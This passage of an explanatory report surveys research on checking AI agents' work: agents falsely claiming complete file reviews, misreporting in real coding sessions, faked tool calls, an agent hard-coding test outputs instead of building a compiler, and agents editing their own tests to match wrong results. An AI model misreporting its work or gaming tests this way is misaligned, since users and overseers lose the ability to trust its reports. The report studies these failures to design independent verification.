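Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in some of the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

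In a further experiment, six of the models had to hand part of the work to other agents. This reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell, from 276 to about 183.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to complete their work. If the scoring system used in training cannot detect whether the work behind a convincing summary took place, an agent may score worse for admitting a gap than for hiding it. Another possibility is that training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they claimed, and so never learned the difference between claiming work and doing it. Neither explanation requires that the agent intend to deceive, and the experiment did not test either.

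These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five kinds of review, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

When agents misreport their work, they seem mostly to claim too much. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, and the false excuses reported by Sethi and colleagues are an exception, but a verifier with limited time should probably check claims of success first.

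### How often this happens in ordinary use

The best estimate of how often agents misreport real work comes from Yang and colleagues. They drew a random sample of real coding sessions and checked 435 work reports against the records. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sample did not depend on complaints, so it includes errors that users may never have noticed.

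These claims vary in seriousness. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Others were small factual errors, such as when an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

Correcting such a problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages.

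Tang and colleagues looked at more sessions, 20,574, but counted only problems that developers objected to or corrected. Of the 16,118 such episodes they found, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work. In one, the agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer immediately hit an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. The share of episodes involving misreporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems overall became less frequent. When agents in code editors and agents run from the command line were analyzed separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group.

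Users also complain online about agents' false reports. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling a delegated task. Of these, 17.3% involved some kind of misrepresentation, including 10.3% in which the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, even though it had reported updating that file.

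The 10.3% figure can't be read as the share of tasks in which agents misreport their actions, because Reddit posts don't show how many tasks went well. People may also be more likely to write about failures that are unusual or infuriating. False reports are especially easy to undercount, because people who believe them have no reason to complain.

Mittal and colleagues tested how well complaints reflect experience by showing 73 frequent users of agents descriptions of the failures. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of them had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). The users' unprompted memories were no better. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it before seeing the description. The survey was limited because only 14 to 17 people rated each failure,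 and they could report only what they had noticed. Complaints are therefore useful for learning what can go wrong, but estimating how often it does requires a random sample of finished work.

### What a reading of the system of record would expose

A verification stage that reads the system of record would catch the airline agent's missing refund. The check works even if the agent lied, as long as the agent cannot alter the system.

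Other false successes are harder to catch because the checker can find real evidence of something other than the requested result. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project. In another, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. A checker that confirmed only that an upload had taken place and that the service was running would have passed both reports.

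Many misleading reports concern work that doesn't change the outside system, such as reading files. The system of record cannot show whether an agent read all 100 files or only 60, so a verifier needs a trustworthy trace of what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a hacking incident in which at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

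| What went wrong | Does the system of record expose it? | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claimed a refund that never happened | Yes | The expected amount and recipient |
| The agent uploaded work to the wrong place | Only if the checker reads the right place | The destination the user asked for |
| The service still ran the old version | Only if the checker compares versions | The version containing the fix |
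| The agent invented an account balance | Only if the checker can read the account | A working route to the data |
| The agent skipped files or used a substitute | No | A reliable trace |
| The agent built the wrong feature or entered the wrong deadline | No | Someone who knows what the user wanted |

A true report can also hide missing work, as the list of actions in Yan's experiment did. If the law firm's agent had written only "The brief is on the docket", a checker working from that sentence instead of the original request would not have looked for the three emails or the deadline.

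## The agent as judge of its own work

Agents often check their work before they report on it. If those checks were reliable enough, the law firm could accept the agent's word and skip the verification stage. In *self-certification*, the agent that did the work also gives the verdict that it is correct.

Self-certification differs from self-checking, in which the agent tests its work and fixes the errors it finds. Both can involve the same tests, but people use the results differently. If the law firm's agent rereads its calendar entry and corrects a typing error, the entry is better whether or not anyone trusts the agent's judgment. If the firm then takes the agent's "checked, no errors" as proof that the date is right, it is relying on self-certification. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a rule for software that allows self-checking but not self-certification.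 The agent can write and run any number of tests, but those tests never count on their own as evidence that the software is ready for release.

### How often agents catch their own mistakes

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, from September 2026, measured how well ten agents checked their own work. Each agent used a different model and attempted 89 tasks three times by typing commands into a computer. The software around the agents contained no instructions to check their solutions.

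An agent may revise its solution several times, so the final result alone does not show whether its checks worked. The researchers therefore looked for the first complete solution, meaning the first one the agent could have submitted, right or wrong. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on where this point came and what the agent's next checks revealed. The researchers then reran the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task and applied the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began checking it.

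In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in a form that a program could check. The agent filled in the missing steps and ran the program, which rejected one step. The replay confirmed that the first solution was wrong. The agent corrected the step, ran the program again and finished with a valid proof.

On average, the agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, but the checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. After a check exposed a real error, the agent reached a correct final solution in 49.36% of cases. A failed check was much more informative than a pass, since 92.65% of the solutions that failed were wrong, while only 51.52% of those that passed were correct.

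| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passes that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
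| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

A "pass" here covers only the first round of checks, and an agent could pass by confirming only that a file existed. Many agents went on to check more, so 51.52% is not the share of final reports that were true. The figures also depend on the three models that read the records. On 20 runs, these models matched human labels 77% to 87% of the time.

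### What a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on how often the agent is right before it checks anything. Bayes' rule gives the relationship. Let *p* be the share of first solutions that are correct, *c* the share of correct solutions that pass, and *d* the share of wrong solutions that the checks detect. Then

*P(correct | pass) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − d))*

The top of the fraction is the share of all solutions that are correct and pass, and the bottom is the share that pass, correct or not. In the study, *c* averaged 90.25% and *d* averaged 61.43%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 first solutions and excludes the checks that gave no usable result (under 1%).

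| | If 30% of first solutions are correct | If 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that pass | 271 of 300 | 722 of 800 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 270 of 700 | 77 of 200 |
| Chance that a pass is correct | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a failed solution is really wrong | 94% | 61% |

The checks are equally good in both columns. A correct solution is about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (90.25% against 38.57%), so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.3, whatever share of first solutions is correct. If that share is 30%, a solution that passes has about a 50% chance of being correct. If it is 80%, the chance is about 90%. A pass from the same verifier can therefore be good reason to accept the work in one setting but not in another.

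However, most of the confidence in the second setting comes from the agent's record, since someone who accepted every solution without checking would already be right 80% of the time. A failed check also becomes less reliable as a sign of error as the agent improves, because there are fewer wrong solutions to catch and more correct ones that can fail by mistake.

The agents in the study roughly follow this pattern. A pass from Opus-4.8 was more than twice as likely to be correct as one from Qwen3.5-9B, mainly because Opus-4.8 got far more of its first solutions right, although it detected a smaller share of its own errors than Qwen3.5-9B did. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. In its tests, 15 models judged answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and errors by stronger models were harder to detect. Those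 models were older and could not run anything to test an answer, so the comparison with terminal agents is loose. The lower detection rate makes little difference to the example. If 80% of first solutions were right, a pass would be correct 88% of the time with GPT-5.5's rates, instead of 90%.

The law firm would need a separate estimate of *p* for each kind of job. Its agent might upload documents correctly almost every time but often choose the wrong starting date for a deadline. "Checked and passed" would then justify much more confidence in the upload than in the deadline. The firm has to get these estimates from a sample of finished jobs that someone other than the agent has checked, not from the agent's own reports.

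### The case for letting agents check

Self-checking can still improve an agent's work. In the study of terminal agents, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Every agent improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 points.

This gain reflects everything the agents did after the first complete solution, including the work of later rounds, and there was no comparison group of agents that could not run checks. For GPT-5.5, repairing errors that the first round exposed accounts for about 19 of its 29 points. Most of the rest must come from mistakes that the first round missed and the agent fixed later.

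The researchers also trained smaller models to check their work better. A smaller model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, the teacher, then takes over the session, including the student's files and command history, with instructions to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers kept only the sessions that ended in a correct solution and removed the special instructions from them. They then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's steps, using the student's own earlier steps only as context.

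The teacher's instructions require a fairly demanding self-check. A statement that the task is complete does not count as evidence. The check must examine the real result after the last change, and its expected answer must not come from the work it is testing. If a check fails, the teacher must consider whether the check itself is wrong before changing the work.

In the standard method, the teacher does the whole task, so the student sees how to check a strong model's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's. The researchers compared the two methods on three Qwen3.5 models, using the same tasks and about 7,500 training examples per model. Training on the teacher's checks raised the share of tasks solved by 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points, which was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than the standard method did. On a separate benchmark of software bugs, the standard method lowered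 scores by 6.4 to 25.9 points, while training on checks changed them by between -2.2 and +4.3 points.

About 5.5 points of the 12.7-point average gain came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the agents did afterwards, so the training did more than improve checking. The results measure how many tasks the agents solved, so they don't show whether a pass from an agent is better evidence after training.

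A model may also be able to find a problem that it ignores while doing the main task. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested this with 91 cases in US tax law. They inserted contradictions to make 108 new versions. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes separately in one sentence and jointly in another. Six models had to calculate the tax, or return "null" if the facts did not determine it.

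Four of the models came within 10% of the correct amount on 89% to 97% of the original cases. But they returned "null" for at most 15% of the contradictory cases, and for 63% to 76% they gave the answer to the original case without indicating a problem. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models, in a separate call, whether the facts were complete and consistent, the four flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Repeating the calculation was less useful, because disagreement among three attempts at each case would have flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

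Sadowski and Chudziak don't establish why the models missed the contradictions when calculating, but they suggest that a missing fact stops the calculation, whereas two conflicting facts let the model choose one and continue. The models rarely made the same mistake when a number was missing; they often returned "null" and almost never gave the original answer.

The extra check can block a bad answer automatically, because the software replaces the model's calculation with "null" if the model flags a contradiction. This raised the rate of "null" answers on contradictory cases to between 71% and 83% across all six models. It also blocked some correct answers, which lowered accuracy on the original cases by up to 5.1 points.

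But the four accurate models caught only 30% to 59% of the conflicts about dependents, compared with at least 94% of those about joint or separate filing. Some of the misses may be reasonable, because a child is not always a dependent for tax purposes. The models also reported missing facts in 80% of the original cases, so only their "contradiction" label was useful. And since the same model calculates and checks, it can miss the same conflict twice.

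The experiment also tested whether models detect problems in the facts they receive, not whether they can judge their own answers. Still, it suggests that the law firm could benefit from asking the agent, before requesting a deadline, whether the documents give more than one possible date of service. The agent might then detect that the date typed on the brief differs from the date of the emails.

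Starting a new conversation before asking an agent to judge its work may help too. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix software bugs and then rate the fixes from 0 to 10. When the rating was done in a new conversation, a randomly chosen correct fix scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single response, and to 92% when it gave the rating in its next response. The difference came mainly from higher ratings for wrong fixes. Just telling a model that it had written the fix had little effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but starting a new conversation takes little effort.

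### Why an agent's own tests can mislead

Sion and April give three reasons why software can pass an agent's own tests and still be unreliable. The agent can aim to pass the tests rather than make the software reliable, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the software and the tests, and it may not think to test everything that matters.

Tests become targets when the agent keeps working until they pass. They cover only part of what the program has to do, so many wrong programs could pass them too. Sion and April measure the effect as a gap:

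*Δ = Pr[P passes T_v] − Pr[P passes T_h]*

Here *P* is a program the agent wrote, *T_v* is the set of tests the agent could see, and *T_h* is a hidden set based on the same specification. If 95% of an agent's programs pass the visible tests and 60% pass the hidden ones, the gap is 35 percentage points.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap by comparing the shares of visible and hidden tests that each program passed. Its 30 tasks ranged from a simple data reader to the core of an operating system. The visible tests covered features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them in ways the specification already required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones.

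One agent had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. Instead, it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler, but the software managing the agent selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

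Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", but combining features is harder than building them one at a time, which probably explains some of the gap. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap by 26 points in the database task but increased it by 25 points in the compiler task.

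The agents in *SpecBench* worked with tests that other people had designed, but an agent that writes its own tests can also change them when they fail. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted after having a chance to test them. The programs calculated things such as how structures bend and vibrate. In 12.0% of cases, the agent had changed a test or reinterpreted its result instead of fixing the program. One agent replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

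An agent's tests can mislead even if it never adjusts them. If the agent misunderstands the task, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests, and the tests then pass because they match the program. Hamdi and colleagues found a shared error or untested assumption in 28.5% of the failures. In one, the agent misinterpreted a property of a material in both its program and its expected results. The program passed all the agent's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

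The law firm's deadline shows the same problem. If the agent checks its work by counting again from October 2, it will get October 23 again. The second count can catch an arithmetic error but not the wrong starting date.

An agent can also understand the task and still leave important cases untested. Hamdi and colleagues found inadequate coverage in 73.1% of the failures, making it the most common problem, though a failure could have more than one. One agent tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program later failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3% of the failures, the agent relied on general signs of consistency, such as symmetry, which a wrong answer can also show.

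These percentages cover only runs that ended in a wrong program. They don't show how often agents' checks are inadequate overall, because an agent can test badly and still write a correct program. Language models did most of the sorting and may have misclassified some cases.

Sion and April's own study shows why incomplete tests matter even when the program is correct: they can miss mistakes introduced later. In one service, an agent correctly ensured that a user who retried a payment would not pay twice, even after logging out and back in. But it never tested a retry after a new login. When the researchers planted a fault that broke the protection in that case, all the agent's tests still passed.

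### Which reasons survive as models improve

Tests becoming targets seems to be less of a problem as models get better, at least for small, well-specified tasks. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Sion and April found no gap in their main study, where all 15 programs the agent wrote passed the hidden tests, but those programs were small services with precise specifications. In *SpecBench*, the gap among the worst runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. People are likely to give better agents larger tasks, which may offset some of the improvement.

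Better models should also misread clear instructions less often, and Sion and April did not observe a shared misreading either. But when a better model misreads an instruction, the tests it writes will contain the same misreading unless the expected answers come from somewhere else. Even a very capable agent still has to guess what the user meant by unclear instructions. If the law firm has a file with two possible dates of service, the agent cannot determine which to use by checking its own choice more carefully.

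Of the three problems, incomplete testing has the most evidence from recent models, and it was the only one that Sion and April observed. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 programs and asked them to write tests. The researchers then planted an average of 74 faults in each program and counted how many the tests caught. In a separate exercise, the same agents wrote programs from the same specifications.

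| Model | Planted faults caught by its tests | Reference tests passed by its programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The agents could build most of what the specifications required, but even the best one caught little more than half of the faults. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests tended to cover ordinary use and miss particular combinations. For example, it tested a search command with one file, so it missed a fault that made the command ignore a second file. Misunderstanding the specifications was not the main reason agents missed faults, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it also received a working copy of each program.

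The two columns measure different things. The planted faults were deliberately narrow, and most broke something that only one reference test covered. Models are also getting better at writing tests. Stronger models caught more faults, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its score from 31.3% to 46.5%.

Skill at doing a task does not guarantee skill at testing it. Hamdi and colleagues compared 15 models that could not run code while they worked. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct programs slightly less often, 82.4% of the time, but 82.6% of its tests met the same standard.

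People also write weak tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests by agents and people in open-source projects and found that about 14% of the agents' checks and about 12% of the people's were weak. Some, for instance, confirmed that a value existed but not that it was correct. The agents in *TestSuiteBench* also missed faults in programs they had not written, so authors overlooking gaps in their own work is only part of the problem. Using a different tester will not automatically solve it, although in Sion and April's study a separate copy of the model caught some planted faults that the original agent's tests had missed.

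Better models will make self-certification look more successful even if their checks do not improve, because more of the work will be right to begin with. Suppose 98% of an agent's first solutions are correct and its checks work as well as the average in the study of terminal agents. Out of 1,000 jobs, the agent would pass about 884 of the 980 correct ones and about eight of the 20 wrong ones. About 99% of its passes would be correct, but the eight wrong jobs would get the same verdict as the correct ones that passed.

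## What makes a verifier independent of the agent

The law firm needs a checker that is likely to catch errors the agent's own checks miss and that the agent cannot influence. An *independent verifier* is a checker whose evidence, instructions and incentives the agent does not control. It may be a person, a simple program or another language model.

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, distinguishes three kinds of verifier independence in Standard 1012, which covers checking software (IEEE, 2005). The current edition also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2024). Sion and April adapt the three kinds to AI agents, replacing financial independence with independence of incentives.

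| Kind | What IEEE asks of a team of people | What it means for an agent's verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the software form their own view of the problem and use their own tools | The verifier has its own context and evidence, and perhaps a different model |
| Managerial | A separate organization chooses what to test, how and when | The agent cannot configure, skip or stop the check |
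| Financial (for agents, incentive) | A separate organization controls the budget | The verifier gains nothing from a pass |

Independence is a matter of degree. According to IEEE, a checking team inside the company that develops the software has only partial independence of each kind, because it may share the developers' assumptions, feel pressure from colleagues and depend on the developers' budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examines software for the US Space Shuttle, describes a NASA safety office that reported to the director of its space center and not to the Shuttle program, but received part of its funding from that program. However, the US Air Force found that the further a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings arrived.

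Managerial independence also covers who receives the results. IEEE wants findings to reach managers at the same time as developers, without needing the developers' approval. For the law firm, this means the check should run whenever the agent stops, and the result should go straight to the lawyer. If the agent summarizes the verifier's findings for her, it may leave out the bounced email.

A company can reward a language model verifier for passing work, for example by training it on how often the work goes through. Telling the verifier about the consequences of its verdict may also affect its judgment. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about what would happen to the model being judged. The largest shift came when the sentence said that high scores would put the judged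 model in front of millions of users. One judge then flagged 23.3% of a set of borderline harmful responses instead of 33.1%, although the larger audience seems like a reason to be stricter. A keyword search of the judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

Most of the other shifts were smaller, the judges were older models, and rating safety is different from checking whether an email arrived. But a verifier doesn't need information about what will happen to the agent if the work fails, so the firm can leave that out.

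### Separate authors can make the same mistakes

A second checker helps most if it succeeds where the agent fails. The chance that an error gets past both is

*P(agent wrong and verifier misses it) = P(agent wrong) × P(verifier misses it | agent wrong)*

Suppose the agent and a verifier each calculate deadlines and get 10% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. But if the same cases are difficult for both, the verifier might also fail on half of the deadlines that the agent got wrong. Both would then be wrong 5% of the time, even though each still has a 10% error rate.

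Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether people who work separately make independent errors. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random cases.

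Six of the programs never failed, and the others succeeded in more than 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Instead, this happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One shared fault was in a test of whether three points lay on a straight line. The programmers checked whether the angle at one point was 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. The shared faults they examined also appeared at both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation.

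The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. But AI agents show a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents from several companies had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most widespread mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared across different agents and in all three languages.

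Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which the other two could outvote. Voting does not help when two of the three make the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but still far more often than expected by chance. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Overall, five-program votes achieved 44% of the gain possible with independent failures, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

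These experiments compare programs that solve the same problem, but a verifier can look at different evidence instead of solving the problem again. If the law firm gives the brief to a second agent and asks for the opponents' deadline, that agent may also count from October 2, because that date is typed on the brief. A verifier that starts from the mail server's delivery records is less likely to make this mistake, even if it uses the same model as the first agent.

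### Deciding what to check before the work starts

The framework in Sion and April's *Who Verifies the Builder?* separates three roles. A builder, which is an AI agent, writes a program. A verifier looks for evidence of whether the program does what it should. A person decides what the builder has to demonstrate and whether the evidence is good enough. The process has five steps:

1. **A person approves a verification contract.** For each requirement, the contract lists claims that a test could disprove and the evidence needed to support them. In one example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. One claim is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through a list, a search or an export. The contract also records open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. An agent can draft it, but a person approves it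 before the program exists, so the builder cannot adapt the claims to what it has built.
2. **The verifier writes tests without seeing the program.** It works from the specification and the contract, and these tests then stay fixed. If it saw the program first, it might adopt the builder's interpretation.
3. **The verifier reads the program and adds more tests.** It can also make small damaging changes to copies of the program, to find out whether the tests notice.
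4. **The builder receives counterexamples.** If a test fails, the builder learns what the input was, what happened and which claim this violated. It does not receive the test, because it could then aim to pass the test instead of fixing the problem. The verifier does not suggest a repair either, since it would then be judging its own work. The number of rounds is limited.
5. **A person makes the release decision.** The verifier's report marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and says what the tests did not cover. It gives no overall score, because nobody has established how to combine such different evidence into one number.

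The law firm could write a short contract before its agent starts. Its claims might be that the docket shows the final version of the brief, that all three lawyers received that version on October 6, and that the calendar shows a deadline 21 days after service. Writing the last claim raises the question of what happens to the deadline if an email bounces. The lawyer can consider this before the agent's answer, "October 23", can influence her.

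In one respect, the framework fits software better than it fits an agent's actions. A builder can use counterexamples to correct a program before releasing it. Once the law firm's emails have gone out, counterexamples can lead only to repairs, and the lawyer finally has to decide whether to rely on the result.

A contract also cannot protect the firm if someone forgets to include a claim. Sion and April accept that tests against a specification cannot show that the specification is what people wanted, so they leave its approval to a person.

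### A test with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested parts of this framework on three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They gave the verifiers the specifications directly, so the study did not test whether contracts or reports help people make better decisions. Before the main runs, they registered the hypotheses that a verifier in a fresh context would detect more faults than the builder's own tests, and that changing the verifier's model would make a difference, in either direction.

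Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. Another copy of the same model then acted as a verifier in a new conversation, writing tests first from the specification alone and then with access to the program. GPT-5.5, from another company, did the same. All the finished programs were correct, so the study measured detection on 46 planted faults. Each fault was one small change to a correct program, and the builder's initial tests did not detect any of these changes. The researchers ran everything five times.

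| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room bookings | Equipment loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model, fresh context | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same model in a fresh context detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and 34 equally often. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006 after correction). Most of the ties were faults that everyone detected, so the result depends on a few difficult ones.

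The tests that the verifier wrote before it saw the program caught 213 of the 220 faults its tests found, counting each fault once per run. The later tests caught 186 of the same faults and seven others, but missed 27 that the early tests had caught. Writing tests from the specification also made the verifier notice gaps in the specification. In some runs it asked whether an empty payment key was valid, which the researchers had deliberately left open and the builder never asked about.

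However, the fresh context may not explain the whole improvement. The verifier used about 126,000 tokens (small units of text) per run in addition to the builder's. The study did not compare this with letting the builder use the same number of extra tokens on more tests, so some of the gain could come from the extra testing.

GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier, detecting 13 faults less often and none more often. It may have tested less thoroughly, since it used only about 70,000 tokens per run. Of its tests, 2.3% contradicted correct behavior, compared with 0.7% for the same-model verifier. The study used only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effect of changing the provider from the effect of using a weaker tester, and it does not show that a different model never helps.

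A verifier can also reject good work. A rule requiring programs to pass every test from the same-model verifier before release would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of the problem was caused by the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. After the researchers fixed this, the rule would still have blocked correct programs in eight runs.

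Only 0.7% of the tests were wrong, but the count still reached eight because one wrong test is enough to block a program. In a set of 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about half the time. Some of the wrong tests required behavior that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the computer could not encode.

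One builder noticed the fault in the researchers' software. It replied that the tests had failed because they ran without arguments, and left its program unchanged. This is a good reason to let an agent dispute a failed check, as long as a person sees both the failure and the objection. The study could not measure how often the rule would stop a faulty release, because none of the programs the rule was applied to was faulty.

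### Rules and model judges

A verifier can apply fixed rules, ask a language model for a judgment, or do both. A rule is ordinary code, such as a comparison of two dates, and gives the same answer every time for the same input. A language model can handle questions that nobody has written code to answer, but it may be wrong for reasons that are hard to predict.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, compared the two on computer networks. Their system, EvidenceNet, decides whether agents that change router settings have achieved what the network's operator wanted. A contract written in advance specifies each observation the system needs, including which router must supply it, which command to run, what result counts as success and how recent the observation must be. The system then collects these observations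 in a dossier.

The researchers made four defective copies of each of six sound dossiers. The first copy contained an outdated snapshot, and the second contained the output of a command that the contract did not list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. The fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a router. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, reviewed every dossier three times. They accepted all six sound dossiers, but they also accepted all 24 defective ones every time. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 defective ones.

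The comparison favors the rules, because Zhang and colleagues wrote that checker specifically for these four defects. EvidenceNet's normal rules did not cover them and passed all 24 dossiers too. The experiment therefore supports using rules for defects that someone can describe precisely in advance. It does not show that rules would catch unexpected defects better than models would. The two models were also not the strongest available.

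In another experiment, the normal rules did cover the problem. The researchers prepared 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or were out of date. The rules rejected all 27, while a check of the contents alone accepted them all. EvidenceNet treats every observation as out of date once an agent has changed any setting. The law firm would instead need a waiting time for email, because a message can bounce even if the firm's agent does nothing more.

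Afoud and Wu ran a pilot study to measure how much rules and judges each contribute. A small language model used a search tool to answer questions that each required four linked facts. The rules checked, for example, that an answer wasn't empty and that it named a person when the question called for one. The same model also served as the judge, deciding whether the evidence supported the answer.

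Without checks, the agent kept searching until it reached a limit and never answered a question. With rules but no judge or separate planning step, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. However, the ten runs covered only five questions, and the second attempt at each reproduced the first. The versions with rules also had controls on the search, such as a block on repeating an identical action, and these may explain much of the improvement.

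Across all the versions, rules led to eight of the nine corrections, without any extra model calls. They also had more opportunities, with 24 rejections to the judges' three. About a third of the rejections led to a correction in both cases.

The rules missed a mistake the agent made while answering a question about an Italian navigator's family. The agent identified the wrong person in the second step and based the next step on that answer. Each answer passed because it had the right form and appeared in the source text. In informal runs with larger models, the judge caught some plausible answers that the rules had accepted but the evidence did not support.

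Developers can also write rules to catch errors that a judge finds. In one run, the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. The submission passed every rule, but the judge rejected it, and three lines of code were enough to catch the same mistake in future. Afoud and Wu suggest using judges during development, writing rules for the errors they repeatedly find, and keeping judges for questions of meaning.

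For the law firm, rule-based checks can compare the filed document with the approved version and count deliveries, and a model judge can look for conflicting dates of service. If the model finds any, the lawyer should decide, because the model may be wrong too.

### The same model in a new conversation

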